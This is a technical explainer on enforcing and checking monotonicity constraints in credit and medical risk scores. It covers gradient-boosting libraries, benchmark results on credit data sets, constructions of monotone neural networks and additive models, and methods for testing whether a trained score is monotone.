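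LightGBM also used the midpoint rule. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed two looser versions of the rule. Its example is a square of data points whose predicted value must not fall from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and the next divides the right side into an upper part at 0.5 and a lower part at 0.8. A group of points at the lower left has a true value of 0.7.

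- The midpoint rule caps the group at 0.45.
- The faster of the two new methods caps every leaf on the left at the lowest value now on the right, which is 0.5.
- The slower method compares only leaves at the same height, so the cap is 0.8 and the group gets its true value of 0.7.

This requires more bookkeeping, because a split in one branch can now tighten the bounds in another, so the program has to revisit the rest of the tree. The result also depends on the order of the splits. In the lender's example, the faster method would give both self-employed groups 0.20 if the right branch split first and 0.30 if the left did. Both values miss the ideal 0.25, but on average they are closer to it than the midpoint rule's values.

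Auguste and colleagues also penalized early splits on features with a monotonicity constraint. Such a split near the top of a tree constrains nearly every leaf below it, but a greedy algorithm doesn't account for this when choosing splits. The penalty multiplies the split's apparent gain by a factor that grows with depth. With the penalty parameter set to 2, the factor is 0 at the top two levels, which prevents these splits there, 0.5 at the third level, and 0.75 at the fourth.

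They tested the methods on 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with increasing constraints on age, years of education and weekly hours. Their best method cut the loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at the model's best point. After many rounds the looser methods began to overfit, and some test-set measures fell below those of the midpoint rule. They expected larger gains with larger trees.

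They hoped their work would replace the midpoint rule, but it became an option instead. LightGBM's current documentation lists three methods, "basic", "intermediate" and "advanced". The default is still "basic", so a user who sets only the constraint directions gets the tightest bounds, which over-constrain the predictions according to the documentation. It also lists each of the other two methods as one that should improve results significantly, but the census experiment doesn't support a claim that strong.

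LightGBM's "linear trees" option removes the monotonicity guarantee. Each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a single number, and the library applies the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits the formulas. A formula could therefore lower the risk score as a constrained feature gets worse, even if every split satisfies the constraints.

According to their documentation, CatBoost and the other two libraries all guarantee that the score never falls as the feature rises. Koklev writes that CatBoost achieves this differently, by building symmetric trees, which use the same split condition at every node of a level, and adjusting the leaf values after each round to keep the whole model monotone. He relied on documentation and developers' notes and did not inspect the code of any of the three libraries.

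### Categories and missing values

A monotonicity constraint requires ordered values, and the values of a categorical feature such as occupation have no order. LightGBM and CatBoost allow constraints only on numerical features, as does H2O, another machine-learning library, according to its page *monotone_constraints*. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* explains that the library looks for the best way to divide the categories into two groups at each split, so categories on the high-risk side of one split can be on the low-risk side of the next.

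Ordered categories like tumour grade can be constrained if the modeler codes them as numbers, but the program will accept any numeric code, including one with no sensible order. In a set of Taiwanese credit-card accounts, Koklev constrained risk to rise with the code for marital status, which runs from married to single to "other", because single customers and those in the "other" group default more often on average than married ones. The constraint also prevents "other" from scoring below "single", and his reasoning does not cover that pair.

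Missing values are easier to overlook. By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as smaller than every real one. If risk must rise with the number of missed payments, an applicant with no payment record can never score higher than an otherwise identical one with a clean record. If risk must fall with income, an applicant who leaves income blank can never score lower than an otherwise identical one who reports earning nothing. The constraint enforces both orderings, though nobody may have chosen them. This is the same problem as with the pneumonia patients whose heart rate was recorded as 0, except that here a default setting causes it. For each feature, the user can instead treat missing values as larger than every real one, or forbid them.

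LightGBM has an option to treat zeros as missing. For a count of missed payments, zero is the most common and safest value. Turning the option on could stop the monotonicity constraint from applying to borrowers with no missed payments, so a borrower with none might get a higher risk score than a borrower with one.

### The cost on five credit data sets

How much a constraint reduces accuracy depends on the data. Koklev's benchmark of December 2025 is the broadest measurement for credit scores. For each of five public data sets and each of the three libraries, he fitted one model with constraints and one without, on the same training cases. He tuned both with the same search over 625 combinations of settings (256 for the largest data set), then compared them on the same held-out cases.

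His main measure is the relative loss of AUROC, which he calls the price of monotonicity:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{free}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{free}}} \times 100\%.$$

A fall in AUROC from 0.800 to 0.781 is a relative loss of 2.4%. This figure slightly understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The fall removes about 6% of the model's advantage over guessing.

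He also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better. A prediction of 20% adds 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. The first two percentages below are averages over the three libraries, and the last column, on reversed constraints, is for XGBoost alone.

| Data set | Training cases | Directed features | AUROC loss, % | Brier score worse by, % | AUROC loss with directions reversed, % |
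|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 21.2 |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4 | 12.9 | about 3.7 |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Koklev used a paired bootstrap to see how far chance could explain a difference. He drew 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with replacement, scored both models on each sample to compute the loss, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The range for AUROC excluded zero in 10 of the 15 combinations of data set and library. It included zero for every library on German Credit, which is unsurprising with 300 test cases. CatBoost's AUROC there rose by 0.5% with constraints, but the range ran from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 0.8%.

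The bootstrap resamples only the test cases. Each data set has a single split into training and test data, so the ranges do not show how much the performance lost to the constraints would change if the models were fitted again on other borrowers. This probably matters little for Lending Club, which has over a million loans, but it could matter a good deal for the Polish companies, of which fewer than 5% went bankrupt.

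Only the Polish result should worry a lender. The 12.9% increase in Brier score is small in absolute terms because bankruptcy is rare. Predicting the average rate of 4.7% for every company would give a score of about 0.045, so for any model that beats this, the increase is under 0.006. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged companies really go bankrupt, fell by 14 to 16%, depending on the library. The constraint would affect a bank that acts only on the riskiest few per cent of companies far more than the 2.4% loss in AUROC suggests, because AUROC averages over all pairs of companies and most of those pairs don't involve the top of the list.

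Recalibration would probably reverse only part of the worsening in the Brier score. Koklev attributes it to worse calibration, but the score also worsens when a model separates good and bad cases less well, and the precision-recall figures suggest that this happened here.

He suspects that the loss in predictive performance depends on the number of constrained features relative to the number of cases. The Polish data fit this, and so does Give Me Some Credit, where constraining 60% of the features barely reduced performance with 105,000 training cases. But the five data sets differ in size, coverage and subject, and he did not vary any of these alone. He could easily have tested the idea by refitting the Lending Club models on smaller and smaller samples.

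Some of the Polish directions may also be wrong. The features are financial ratios, which can improve for bad reasons. Sales divided by total assets, for example, also rises when a failing company sells off its assets. The constraint method may have reduced performance too. For LightGBM, Koklev tuned the learning rate, the number of trees, and the size of trees and leaves, but not the constraint method, so he presumably used "basic". LightGBM had the largest performance loss on the Polish data, 2.9%, and looser bounds on 41 features might have helped most there.

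Differences between the libraries were otherwise small, far smaller than those between data sets. The constraints reduced performance by an average of 0.9% in XGBoost and LightGBM and 0.6% in CatBoost.

A model can compensate for constraints on some features by using unconstrained ones, as the bladder cancer model did, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the constraints achieved what the lender wanted. In a GitHub discussion about another kind of boosted model, one participant describes the extreme case, in which a data set contains two copies of a feature and the model uses the unconstrained copy to undo the constraint on the other. Five of the eight Lending Club features were unconstrained, so the constrained models may have kept some of their accuracy this way.

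### Constraints in the wrong direction

The last column of the table shows a test in which Koklev reversed every constraint, so that higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. XGBoost's AUROC fell by 8.6% on average, against 0.9% with the intended directions, and its Brier score worsened by 11.0% instead of 3.0%. On Give Me Some Credit, AUROC fell by 21.2%, which would take a model from 0.85 to about 0.67.

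These losses are so large because the algorithm rejects splits that violate a constraint. If risk really falls with income but the constraint requires it to rise, the algorithm rejects nearly every useful split on income and can do no better than ignore the feature. Reversing a constraint therefore hurts performance roughly as much as deleting the feature, and reversing all of them hurts it as much as deleting all the constrained features. The loss is greatest where the constrained features carry most of the information, as records of late payment do in Give Me Some Credit.

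Koklev concludes that the constraints bind and that the directions he chose match the true relationships. The first conclusion is well supported, but for the second, the test shows only that the directions match the data, and he had used evidence from the training data to choose them. Where treatment has confounded the data, the same test would favour the wrong direction. In the BOXIT trial, recurrence fell as tumour stage rose, so constraining risk to fall with stage would have reduced predictive performance less than the clinically expected constraint that risk rises with stage.

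The risk is greater still if correlation alone sets the directions. A tutorial notebook by Patrick Hall and the company H2O.ai does this with credit-card records, constraining each feature according to the sign of its correlation with default. The method is quick and will give the expected direction for most credit features. On the BOXIT data, it would have constrained the model to follow the inverted effect of tumour stage.

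The test also can't find one wrong direction in a list that is mostly right, because it reverses all the directions together. On the Taiwanese data, Koklev required risk to rise with the customer's credit limit, reasoning that a larger limit means more exposure. Banks usually give higher limits to customers they trust, so the opposite seems at least as plausible. A mistake there might account for part of the 1.1% loss from the constraints, and the large loss from reversing the six payment-delay features would hide the mistake.

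The Polish companies are again the exception, because reversing all 41 constraints made the AUROC loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev takes this as a sign that constraints in either direction hurt performance on these data. He also suggests that constraints may need reconsidering if they lower AUROC about as much as reversed ones do. The Polish list comes close to meeting that criterion, and it would probably be better to constrain only a few ratios with well-established directions.

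### Which borrowers gain and lose

The constraint can change individual scores while average accuracy stays the same. In Koklev's plots for the Taiwanese accounts, the unconstrained model's predicted risk dips at some levels of late payment, so a customer who is further behind can get a lower risk score than one who is less far behind. The constraint flattens the dip, which can raise the scores of customers in the dip, lower the scores of those just before it, or do both.

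Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, fitted XGBoost to Lending Club loans with and without constraints and found that the constraints pulled predictions towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which the researchers think explains why the constrained model did slightly worse.

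*Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for a general audience by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, describes the people affected. It reports that those whose predicted risk rose had looked safe to the unconstrained model and were often younger, with higher incomes, while risky borrowers tended to gain. It gives no figures for either group.

The working paper nevertheless concludes that the constraints would in principle not harm people's access to credit. Whether this is right depends on how the lender uses the score. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% and the constraint moves every score a tenth of the way towards it. A borrower at 9% moves to 10.1%, and one at 31% moves to 29.9%. A lender with a cut-off at 10% now refuses the first borrower, and a lender with a cut-off at 30% now accepts the second. If the lender approves a fixed share of applicants, it approves the same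 people as before, because their ranking hasn't changed. If it sets interest rates by predicted risk, safe borrowers pay more and risky ones pay less.

A uniform pull towards the average like this would leave the AUROC unchanged too. It would lower defaulters' scores the most because they start higher, so the larger fall among defaulters does not by itself explain a poorer ranking. For the ranking to worsen, some defaulters must have dropped below borrowers who repaid, and these changes in order matter more for access to credit than the pull towards the average.

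Some of the pull may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of monotonicity. The borrowers who score as safest under one model will score as a little less safe on average under almost any other, because some of them got their extreme scores by luck. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues could separate the two effects by fitting a second unconstrained model with a different random seed or sample and checking whether it moves the same borrowers' scores less than the constrained model does.

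The two Lending Club studies also report somewhat different effects on accuracy. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso found a difference in the second decimal place of predictive accuracy. Koklev's 0.1% would be a difference of less than 0.001 on an AUROC of 0.7. The studies used different features, and perhaps different measures of accuracy, so both figures can be correct. The figures show that even for a single lender, how much a monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy depends on which features the model has and which of them it constrains.

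## How can neural networks and additive models be made monotone?

A neural network passes a case's features through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to each result. Writing $h^{(0)} = x$ for the features, the layers compute

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\big).$$

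The last layer usually has no activation function and outputs the raw score, which the logistic function turns into a probability. A boosting program keeps its trees monotone by rejecting splits and clipping leaves, but a network has neither. Changing one weight in a network can also move the score of every case, so the constraint has to apply to the weights or to the form of the network.

### Non-negative weights

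The simplest construction requires every weight to be at least zero and the activation to be non-decreasing. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof that this makes the score monotone. For two cases with $x \le x'$ on every feature, let $h$ and $h'$ be their outputs after some layer. If $h \le h'$ in every entry, the next layer preserves the inequality, because it sums the entries with non-negative weights, adds the same bias to both sides, and applies a non-decreasing activation. The inequality holds for the input features, so it holds after every layer and for the final score.

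Standard training methods can make a weight negative. To prevent this, a program can store an unrestricted number $v$ for each weight and use $v^2$, $|v|$ or $e^v$ as the weight. If a higher value of a feature means lower risk, the modeler reverses the feature's sign first.

An undirected feature $z$ can have first-layer weights of either sign, as long as all later weights are non-negative. This is equivalent to giving the network both $z$ and $-z$ as inputs with non-negative weights. Two cases with different values of $z$ are then incomparable, because each is higher on one of the two inputs. The monotonicity constraint therefore does not restrict how $z$ affects the score.

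*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) traces the idea to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the constraint is stricter than necessary, since a network can have negative weights and still be monotone, such as one that computes $3x - x$. With the most common activation, the constraint also excludes functions that a risk score needs.

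### Why ReLU networks cannot level off

That activation is ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying a non-decreasing convex function such as ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function. Every layer's output is therefore convex, and so is the raw score.

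Suppose the log-odds of default should rise by 1 with the first missed payment and stay there with the second, so that the targets for 0, 1 and 2 missed payments are 0, 1 and 1. A network with two ReLU units computes

$$s(x) = b + w_1 \max(0, x) + w_2 \max(0, x-1).$$

With $b = 0$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, the score fits all three targets. But its slope is $w_1$ up to the first missed payment and $w_1 + w_2$ after it, so with non-negative weights the score can't level off. The best least-squares fit under that constraint is a straight line with $b = 1/6$, $w_1 = 1/2$ and $w_2 = 0$, which gives 0.17, 0.67 and 1.17. Adding more units would not improve the fit. If the true log-odds stay at 1, a borrower with ten missed payments has a 73% risk of default, but the line gives 99%.

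Passing a convex raw score through the logistic function doesn't solve this. Once the raw score starts rising with a feature, it must keep rising at least as fast, so the predicted risk approaches 100% as the feature grows. The raw score is also convex in features with no required direction, even though their first-layer weights can be positive or negative. It can be high at both extremes of body temperature, for example, but it can't be highest in the middle.

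*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) shows the same flaw on the curve $x^3$ between −1 and 1, which is concave on the left and convex on the right. Increasing the number of units in a constrained ReLU network from 2 to 32 hardly improved the fit.

An S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which is convex at low values and concave at high ones, avoids the problem in theory. But *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains why such networks are hard to train. A sigmoid's outputs are all positive, so non-negative weights make the sums in the next layer large, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, then nearly vanishes. In the paper's test with random starting weights, the average gradient of a four-layer sigmoid network was 0.0019. Constrained ReLU networks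 had the opposite problem, with an average gradient of 3.5 at four layers and 3,311 at ten.

### Mixing the activations or flipping the signs

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the non-negative weights but divide each layer's units among three activations. For ReLU these are:

- the original, $\max(0, z)$, which is convex;
- its reflection, $-\max(0, -z) = \min(0, z)$, which is concave;
- a bounded one that clips $z$ to the range from −1 to 1.

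One concave unit now fits the missed-payment example, because $1 + \min(0, x-1)$ gives 0, 1 and 1. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded, closed range of inputs. Undirected features get free weights in the first layer, or go through a separate unconstrained network whose outputs feed into the monotone part. The modeler has to choose how many units get each activation.

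*Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2024) uses a single activation function in the monotone path, a ReLU with an upper limit, and keeps the weights there positive by exponentiating the learned parameters. Undirected features go through a separate path of ordinary ReLU units, which feeds into the monotone path at each later layer. Directed features never enter this unconstrained path, so no negative weight can reverse their effect.

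Sartor and colleagues show that neither a bounded activation nor a third type of unit is necessary. Their theorem concerns networks with non-negative weights and four layers, three of them hidden. The activations must be non-decreasing and level off on alternating sides, as $\max(0,z)$ does on the left and $\min(0,z)$ on the right. Such a network can match any monotone function on any finite set of points. The proof builds the network layer by layer:

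1. For each pair of points with different targets, a unit in the first layer draws a boundary between them. A boundary with non-negative weights always exists, because the point with the higher target must exceed the other on at least one feature.
2. The second layer combines these boundaries into a region around each point that excludes every point with a higher target.
3. The third layer combines the regions into sets, each containing exactly the points with a target at or above some level.
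4. The last layer starts from the lowest target and adds the step from each level to the next. All the steps are non-negative, so the weights are too.

The same result holds with ReLU alone if every weight is zero or less. Two sign reversals cancel out, so a network with an even number of such layers is still increasing, but the reversals turn the ReLUs in every other layer into their concave reflections. In the missed-payment example, $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ has two negative weights and gives the required 0, 1 and 1. With ReLU, non-positive weights are therefore more expressive than non-negative ones.

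The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, or that the network will be small. The network in the proof may need a first-layer unit for every pair of points, which is 499,500 units for 1,000 cases, and its weights can grow without limit. Networks with non-positive weights also train badly from an ordinary initialization. If the features are non-negative and the biases are zero, the first layer outputs only zeros and the gradient is also zero.

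The version that Sartor and colleagues tested therefore lets the weights have either sign. It separates a weight matrix into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$ and computes

$$W^+\sigma(h) + W^-\sigma(-h) + b.$$

The first term rises with $h$. In the second term, $\sigma(-h)$ falls as $h$ rises, so multiplying it by a negative weight makes the term rise too. The sign of a weight therefore determines whether its contribution is convex or concave, and the sign can change freely during training. The average gradient was 0.010 at four layers and 1.26 at ten. The proof requires an activation that levels off on at least one side. It is an open question whether one that never levels off, such as leaky ReLU, could also work.

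### Integrating a positive network

A function is increasing if its slope is always positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore train a network $g$ to represent the slope and integrate it:

$$F(x, z) = \int_0^x g\big(t, k(z)\big)\,dt + \beta\big(k(z)\big).$$

The only constraint on $g$ is a final activation that keeps its output positive. The other features $z$ enter through an unconstrained network $k$, so they can change both the level and the shape of the curve in any way. The construction can approximate any continuously differentiable increasing function of $x$.

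Wehenkel and Louppe designed it for estimating probability distributions, where each transformation has to be increasing in only one variable at a time. A risk score with several directed features has to be monotone in each of them. The formula doesn't guarantee monotonicity in features that enter through $k$, so a second directed feature can't enter that way. One could add up a separate integral for each directed feature, but then the directed features could not interact.

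The guarantee holds for the exact integral, but the program approximates it from the slope at a limited number of points. Suppose the slope is 1 at $x=0$, 3 at $x=1$ and 0.2 at $x=2$. A crude rule that averages the slopes at 0 and $x$ and multiplies by $x$ gives 2 at $x=1$ but 1.2 at $x=2$, so the computed score falls. Wehenkel and Louppe use a much more accurate rule, but it needs more points the more sharply the slope can change.

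### Lattices

A lattice model is a look-up table with interpolation. It stores a value $\theta$ for each corner of a grid and averages the values of the corners around a case. For two features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00} + x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01} + x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}.$$

The slope in $x_1$ is $(1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$, a weighted average of two differences between corners. The score is monotone in $x_1$ exactly when $\theta_{10} \ge \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \ge \theta_{01}$, so it is enough to enforce these inequalities during training. The modeler omits them for a feature with no required direction.

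With two grid points per feature, the score is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. Lattice models allow nonlinear shapes by first passing each feature through a calibrator, a piecewise-linear function that must never decrease if the score is constrained to be monotone in that feature. A calibrator that rises to 1 at the first missed payment and then stays flat would handle the missed-payment example.

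The main difficulty is size, because a lattice over $d$ features needs at least $2^d$ corners, or over a million for 20 features. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe these networks as the most widely used monotone networks in practice when they wrote, but also as rigid and needing very many parameters.

### Limiting the slope and adding a line

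Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network $g$ whose slope in every feature lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and add a line with slope $\lambda$ for each feature in the directed set $S$:

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The slope in a directed feature is then between 0 and $2\lambda$. The sum excludes undirected features, so their slopes can be anywhere from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$. In the missed-payment example with $\lambda = 0.5$, $g$ rises by 0.5 up to the first missed payment and then falls by 0.5 with each further one. Adding the line, which has slope 0.5, changes these slopes to 1 and 0.

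A common method limits the length of the gradient of $g$, the square root of the sum of its squared slopes. This prevents the score from being flat in two directed features at once, because both slopes of $g$ would have to be $-\lambda$, giving a length of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, which is over the limit. Nolte and colleagues therefore limit each slope separately, by restricting the sum of absolute weights in each column of each weight matrix. They also replace ReLU with an activation that sorts small groups of values, because a ReLU network with limited weights can't reach the maximum slope everywhere.

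The network can't learn an effect steeper than the limit $\lambda$, as Kim and Lee object, but the modeler can raise $\lambda$. With a low limit, small errors in the inputs change the score only slightly. This was useful for the original application, the LHCb experiment at CERN, which uses such a network to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. The proof that these networks can approximate every suitable function covers a slightly different way of limiting the weights from the one Nolte and colleagues mainly use, but they report finding no function that their version failed to fit.

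### Bounds from two evaluations

Monotone networks make it easy to bound a score when some inputs are uncertain. If a lender knows an applicant's directed features only within ranges, setting every feature to the best end of its range gives the lowest possible risk score, and setting every feature to the worst end gives the highest, so two evaluations are enough to find both.

In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) extend this to functions with no fixed direction by training the difference of two monotone networks, $\Phi_+ - \Phi_-$. The lower bound over an input range is $\Phi_+$ at the low end minus $\Phi_-$ at the high end, and the upper bound is the reverse. These bounds can be loose. In one example, the true values run from 0 to 1, but the bounds are −2 and 2 for one pair of networks and −1 and 1 for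 another pair that represents the same function. Their training method therefore penalises wide bounds.

### Accuracy of the different constructions

Sartor and colleagues compare most of these methods on five public data sets. Three involve risk scores for reoffending (COMPAS), loan default and heart disease. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each method classified correctly.

| Method | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease |
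|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 63.7 ± 0.1 | – |
| Penalty training followed by a proof (next section) | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 89 ± 1 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 86 ± 2 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 89 ± 0 |
| Kim and Lee | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 4 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 90 ± 2 |
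| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 94 ± 1 |

The new method was best or tied for best on every dataset, but usually by a small margin. On COMPAS and the loan data, the old sigmoid network was within 0.2 points of it. Sartor and colleagues trained networks with only a few layers of 16 units on these data, so vanishing gradients may not have mattered much. The sigmoid network was clearly worse at predicting cars' fuel consumption, with a mean squared error of 10.3 against 7.3 for the new method.

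The ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because they seem to reflect repeated fits with different random starts and not the choice of test cases. COMPAS has 6,172 cases. If a fifth of them were the test set, an accuracy of 69% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest accuracies in the column differ by only 1.6 points. The comparison also combines results from different teams. The row for Nolte and colleagues matches the figures in their own paper, so the inventors of each method probably tuned it themselves.

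These data sets may also be too simple to distinguish the methods. On COMPAS, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 parameters, while the network trained with a penalty reached 68.8% with 23,112. The table includes no unconstrained network, so it does not show how much monotonicity lowers accuracy. For a risk score, it seems more sensible to choose a construction by how well it handles several directed features and their interactions than by these differences in accuracy.

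### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \alpha + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

An additive model is monotone in feature $j$ exactly when the curve $f_j$ never falls, which is easy to check on a plot. Features without a monotonicity constraint can have curves of any shape. In a neural additive model, each curve is a small network with a single input, so any of the constructions above can make it monotone. But a purely additive model cannot represent interactions, such as an effect of age on pneumonia risk that depends on whether the patient has cancer.

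### Requiring one feature to matter more than another

Monotonicity in each feature does not guarantee that a payment 90 days late counts for more than one 30 days late. Chen and Ye therefore study pairwise monotonicity. Let $x_\beta$ be the feature that should matter more and $x_\gamma$ the other. For any positive amount $c$, and with all other features fixed, the condition is

$$f(x_\beta,\; x_\gamma + c) \;\le\; f(x_\beta + c,\; x_\gamma).$$

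Strong pairwise monotonicity requires that an increase in the more important of two features add at least as much risk as an equal increase in the other, whatever their current values. For example, another payment 90 days late should add at least as much risk as another payment 30 days late, however many of each the borrower already has. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only where the two features are equal ($x_\beta = x_\gamma$). The weak form suits recent and old missed payments, because a borrower's first old missed payment might reasonably add more risk than her fifth recent one.

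An additive model can satisfy the weak condition if the curve for $x_\beta$ is at least as steep as the curve for $x_\gamma$ at each value. The strong condition is much harder to satisfy, because the flattest part of the first curve must be at least as steep as the steepest part of the second. If the effect of 90-day arrears ever levels off completely, the curve for 30-day arrears has to be flat throughout, so 30-day arrears have no effect on the score.

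Chen and Ye found violations in all three data sets they examined. On Give Me Some Credit, they fitted an additive model that satisfied the weak condition. Its curves had these values:

| Number of arrears | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment of each kind scores 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the mildest one runs past 60 days, she has two in the middle column and one in the last, and her total falls to 3.4, so paying later lowers her predicted risk.

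The COMPAS data gave a similar result for felonies and misdemeanours. An additive model without constraints assigned 0.37 to three felonies and 0.65 to one felony and one misdemeanour. With the weak condition, two felonies still got 0.37, while one of each got 0.50. In records of 299 patients with heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes improved predicted survival in the unconstrained additive model, and smoking was worse than either. With so few patients, this could easily be noise.

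AUROC again did not reveal the monotonicity violations. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranged from 79.5% for an ordinary neural network to 80.2% for the model with all the constraints, and on COMPAS it was between 71.7% and 71.9% for every model.

To satisfy the strong condition, Chen and Ye replace the separate curves for related features with one joint function and leave the rest of the model additive. In the credit model, the late payer's score then rises from 3.1 to 3.2 instead of falling. Some other comparisons are ties, at least to one decimal place. A single 30-day arrear and a single 60-day arrear each score 1.7, so the model satisfies the condition but doesn't distinguish between them.

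One approach adds monotonicity penalties, computes them on a grid of points, and increases their weight until they reach zero. It has no method for certifying that the model is monotone, so the model could still violate the constraints between grid points.

For counts such as arrears, recoding the features can guarantee the strong condition by construction. Let $u$ be the number of arrears of at least 30 days and $v$ the number of at least 90 days, leaving out the middle band for simplicity. Turning a 30-day arrear into a 90-day one leaves $u$ unchanged and raises $v$ by one, so a score that is monotone in $u$ and $v$ cannot fall. Every score that is monotone in both original counts and satisfies the strong condition is also monotone in $u$ and $v$, so the recoding excludes no valid scores. A constrained boosted tree could use the same recoding.

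Recoding the counts also allows an additive model to level off as arrears of both kinds accumulate. In an invented example from Chen and Ye, the risk of default is 20% with one mild arrear, 30% with two, 30% with one serious arrear and 40% with two. The true risk with one of each is 35%, but the data contain no such borrower. An additive model of the original counts fits all the observed cases and predicts 20 + 30 = 50% for this borrower, more than for someone with two serious arrears. An additive model of the recoded counts fits the observed cases equally well, with 20 points for the first arrear of any kind, 10 for the second, and 10 more if at least one is serious. It predicts 40% for the borrower with one of each, which is still too high but no higher than the risk with two serious arrears.

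## How can one check that a trained score is monotone?

A lender that buys a risk score from a vendor may not know how the vendor fitted it, and a software fault or an overlooked setting can break even a built-in constraint. In both cases someone has to check the finished model. Testing a sample of pairs of inputs can find a violation but cannot show that none exists. Verification covers every pair in a stated range and produces either a proof or a counterexample if it finishes, but it may take too long to do so.

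### Testing pairs of cases

The simplest test is to draw a random case, make it worse on one or more directed features, leave the other features alone and compare the two scores. If a fraction $p$ of such pairs are violations, $n$ independent draws will contain no violations with probability $(1-p)^n$. If a run of 1,000 pairs contains none, a violation rate above 0.3% is unlikely, because at that rate only 5% of runs would contain none. But if the rate is one in 100,000, a run of 1,000 pairs will contain no violations 99% of the time.

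The result also depends on which cases the tester checks. The direction test on the bladder cancer models started from real patients, so it gave little evidence about combinations of values that no patient had. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the COMPAS data on reoffending. It plots a neural network's score for one person against each of the four directed features, and every curve goes the right way. Yet another case, no worse on any of the four and equal on the rest, had a higher score. If the first case is changed into the second one feature at a time, at least one change must move the score in the wrong direction, but that change starts from an intermediate case that the four plots don't show.

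Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, compared three ways of choosing the pairs. They trained nine kinds of classifier on ten data sets, which gave 90 models, and allowed about 1,000 pairs per model. A general-purpose random testing tool found violations in 42 models. Adaptive random testing, which prefers pairs far from those already tried, found them in 58. Their own method, which uses a solver to choose the pairs, found them in 68. It works as follows:

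1. Run the model on many inputs, most of them random, and fit a single decision tree to its predictions.
2. Use a solver to find a violation in the tree.
3. Try the same pair on the actual model, and stop if it is a violation there too.
4. If it isn't, have the solver produce more pairs, for example by ruling out the values already found or by forcing a case down a different branch, and try those.
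5. If none of them works, add the model's predictions for these pairs to the tree's training data, refit the tree and start again from step 2.

The solver's proofs apply only to the substitute tree. For 7 of the 90 models, the search ended at once because the first tree had no violations, but the model itself could still have some. Nine models that passed the solver-guided test failed one of the other two tests, so at least 77 of the 90 had violations. Nobody knows whether the other 13 are monotone. The tests also compared predicted classes, not scores, so they would have missed any reversal that left both cases in the same class.

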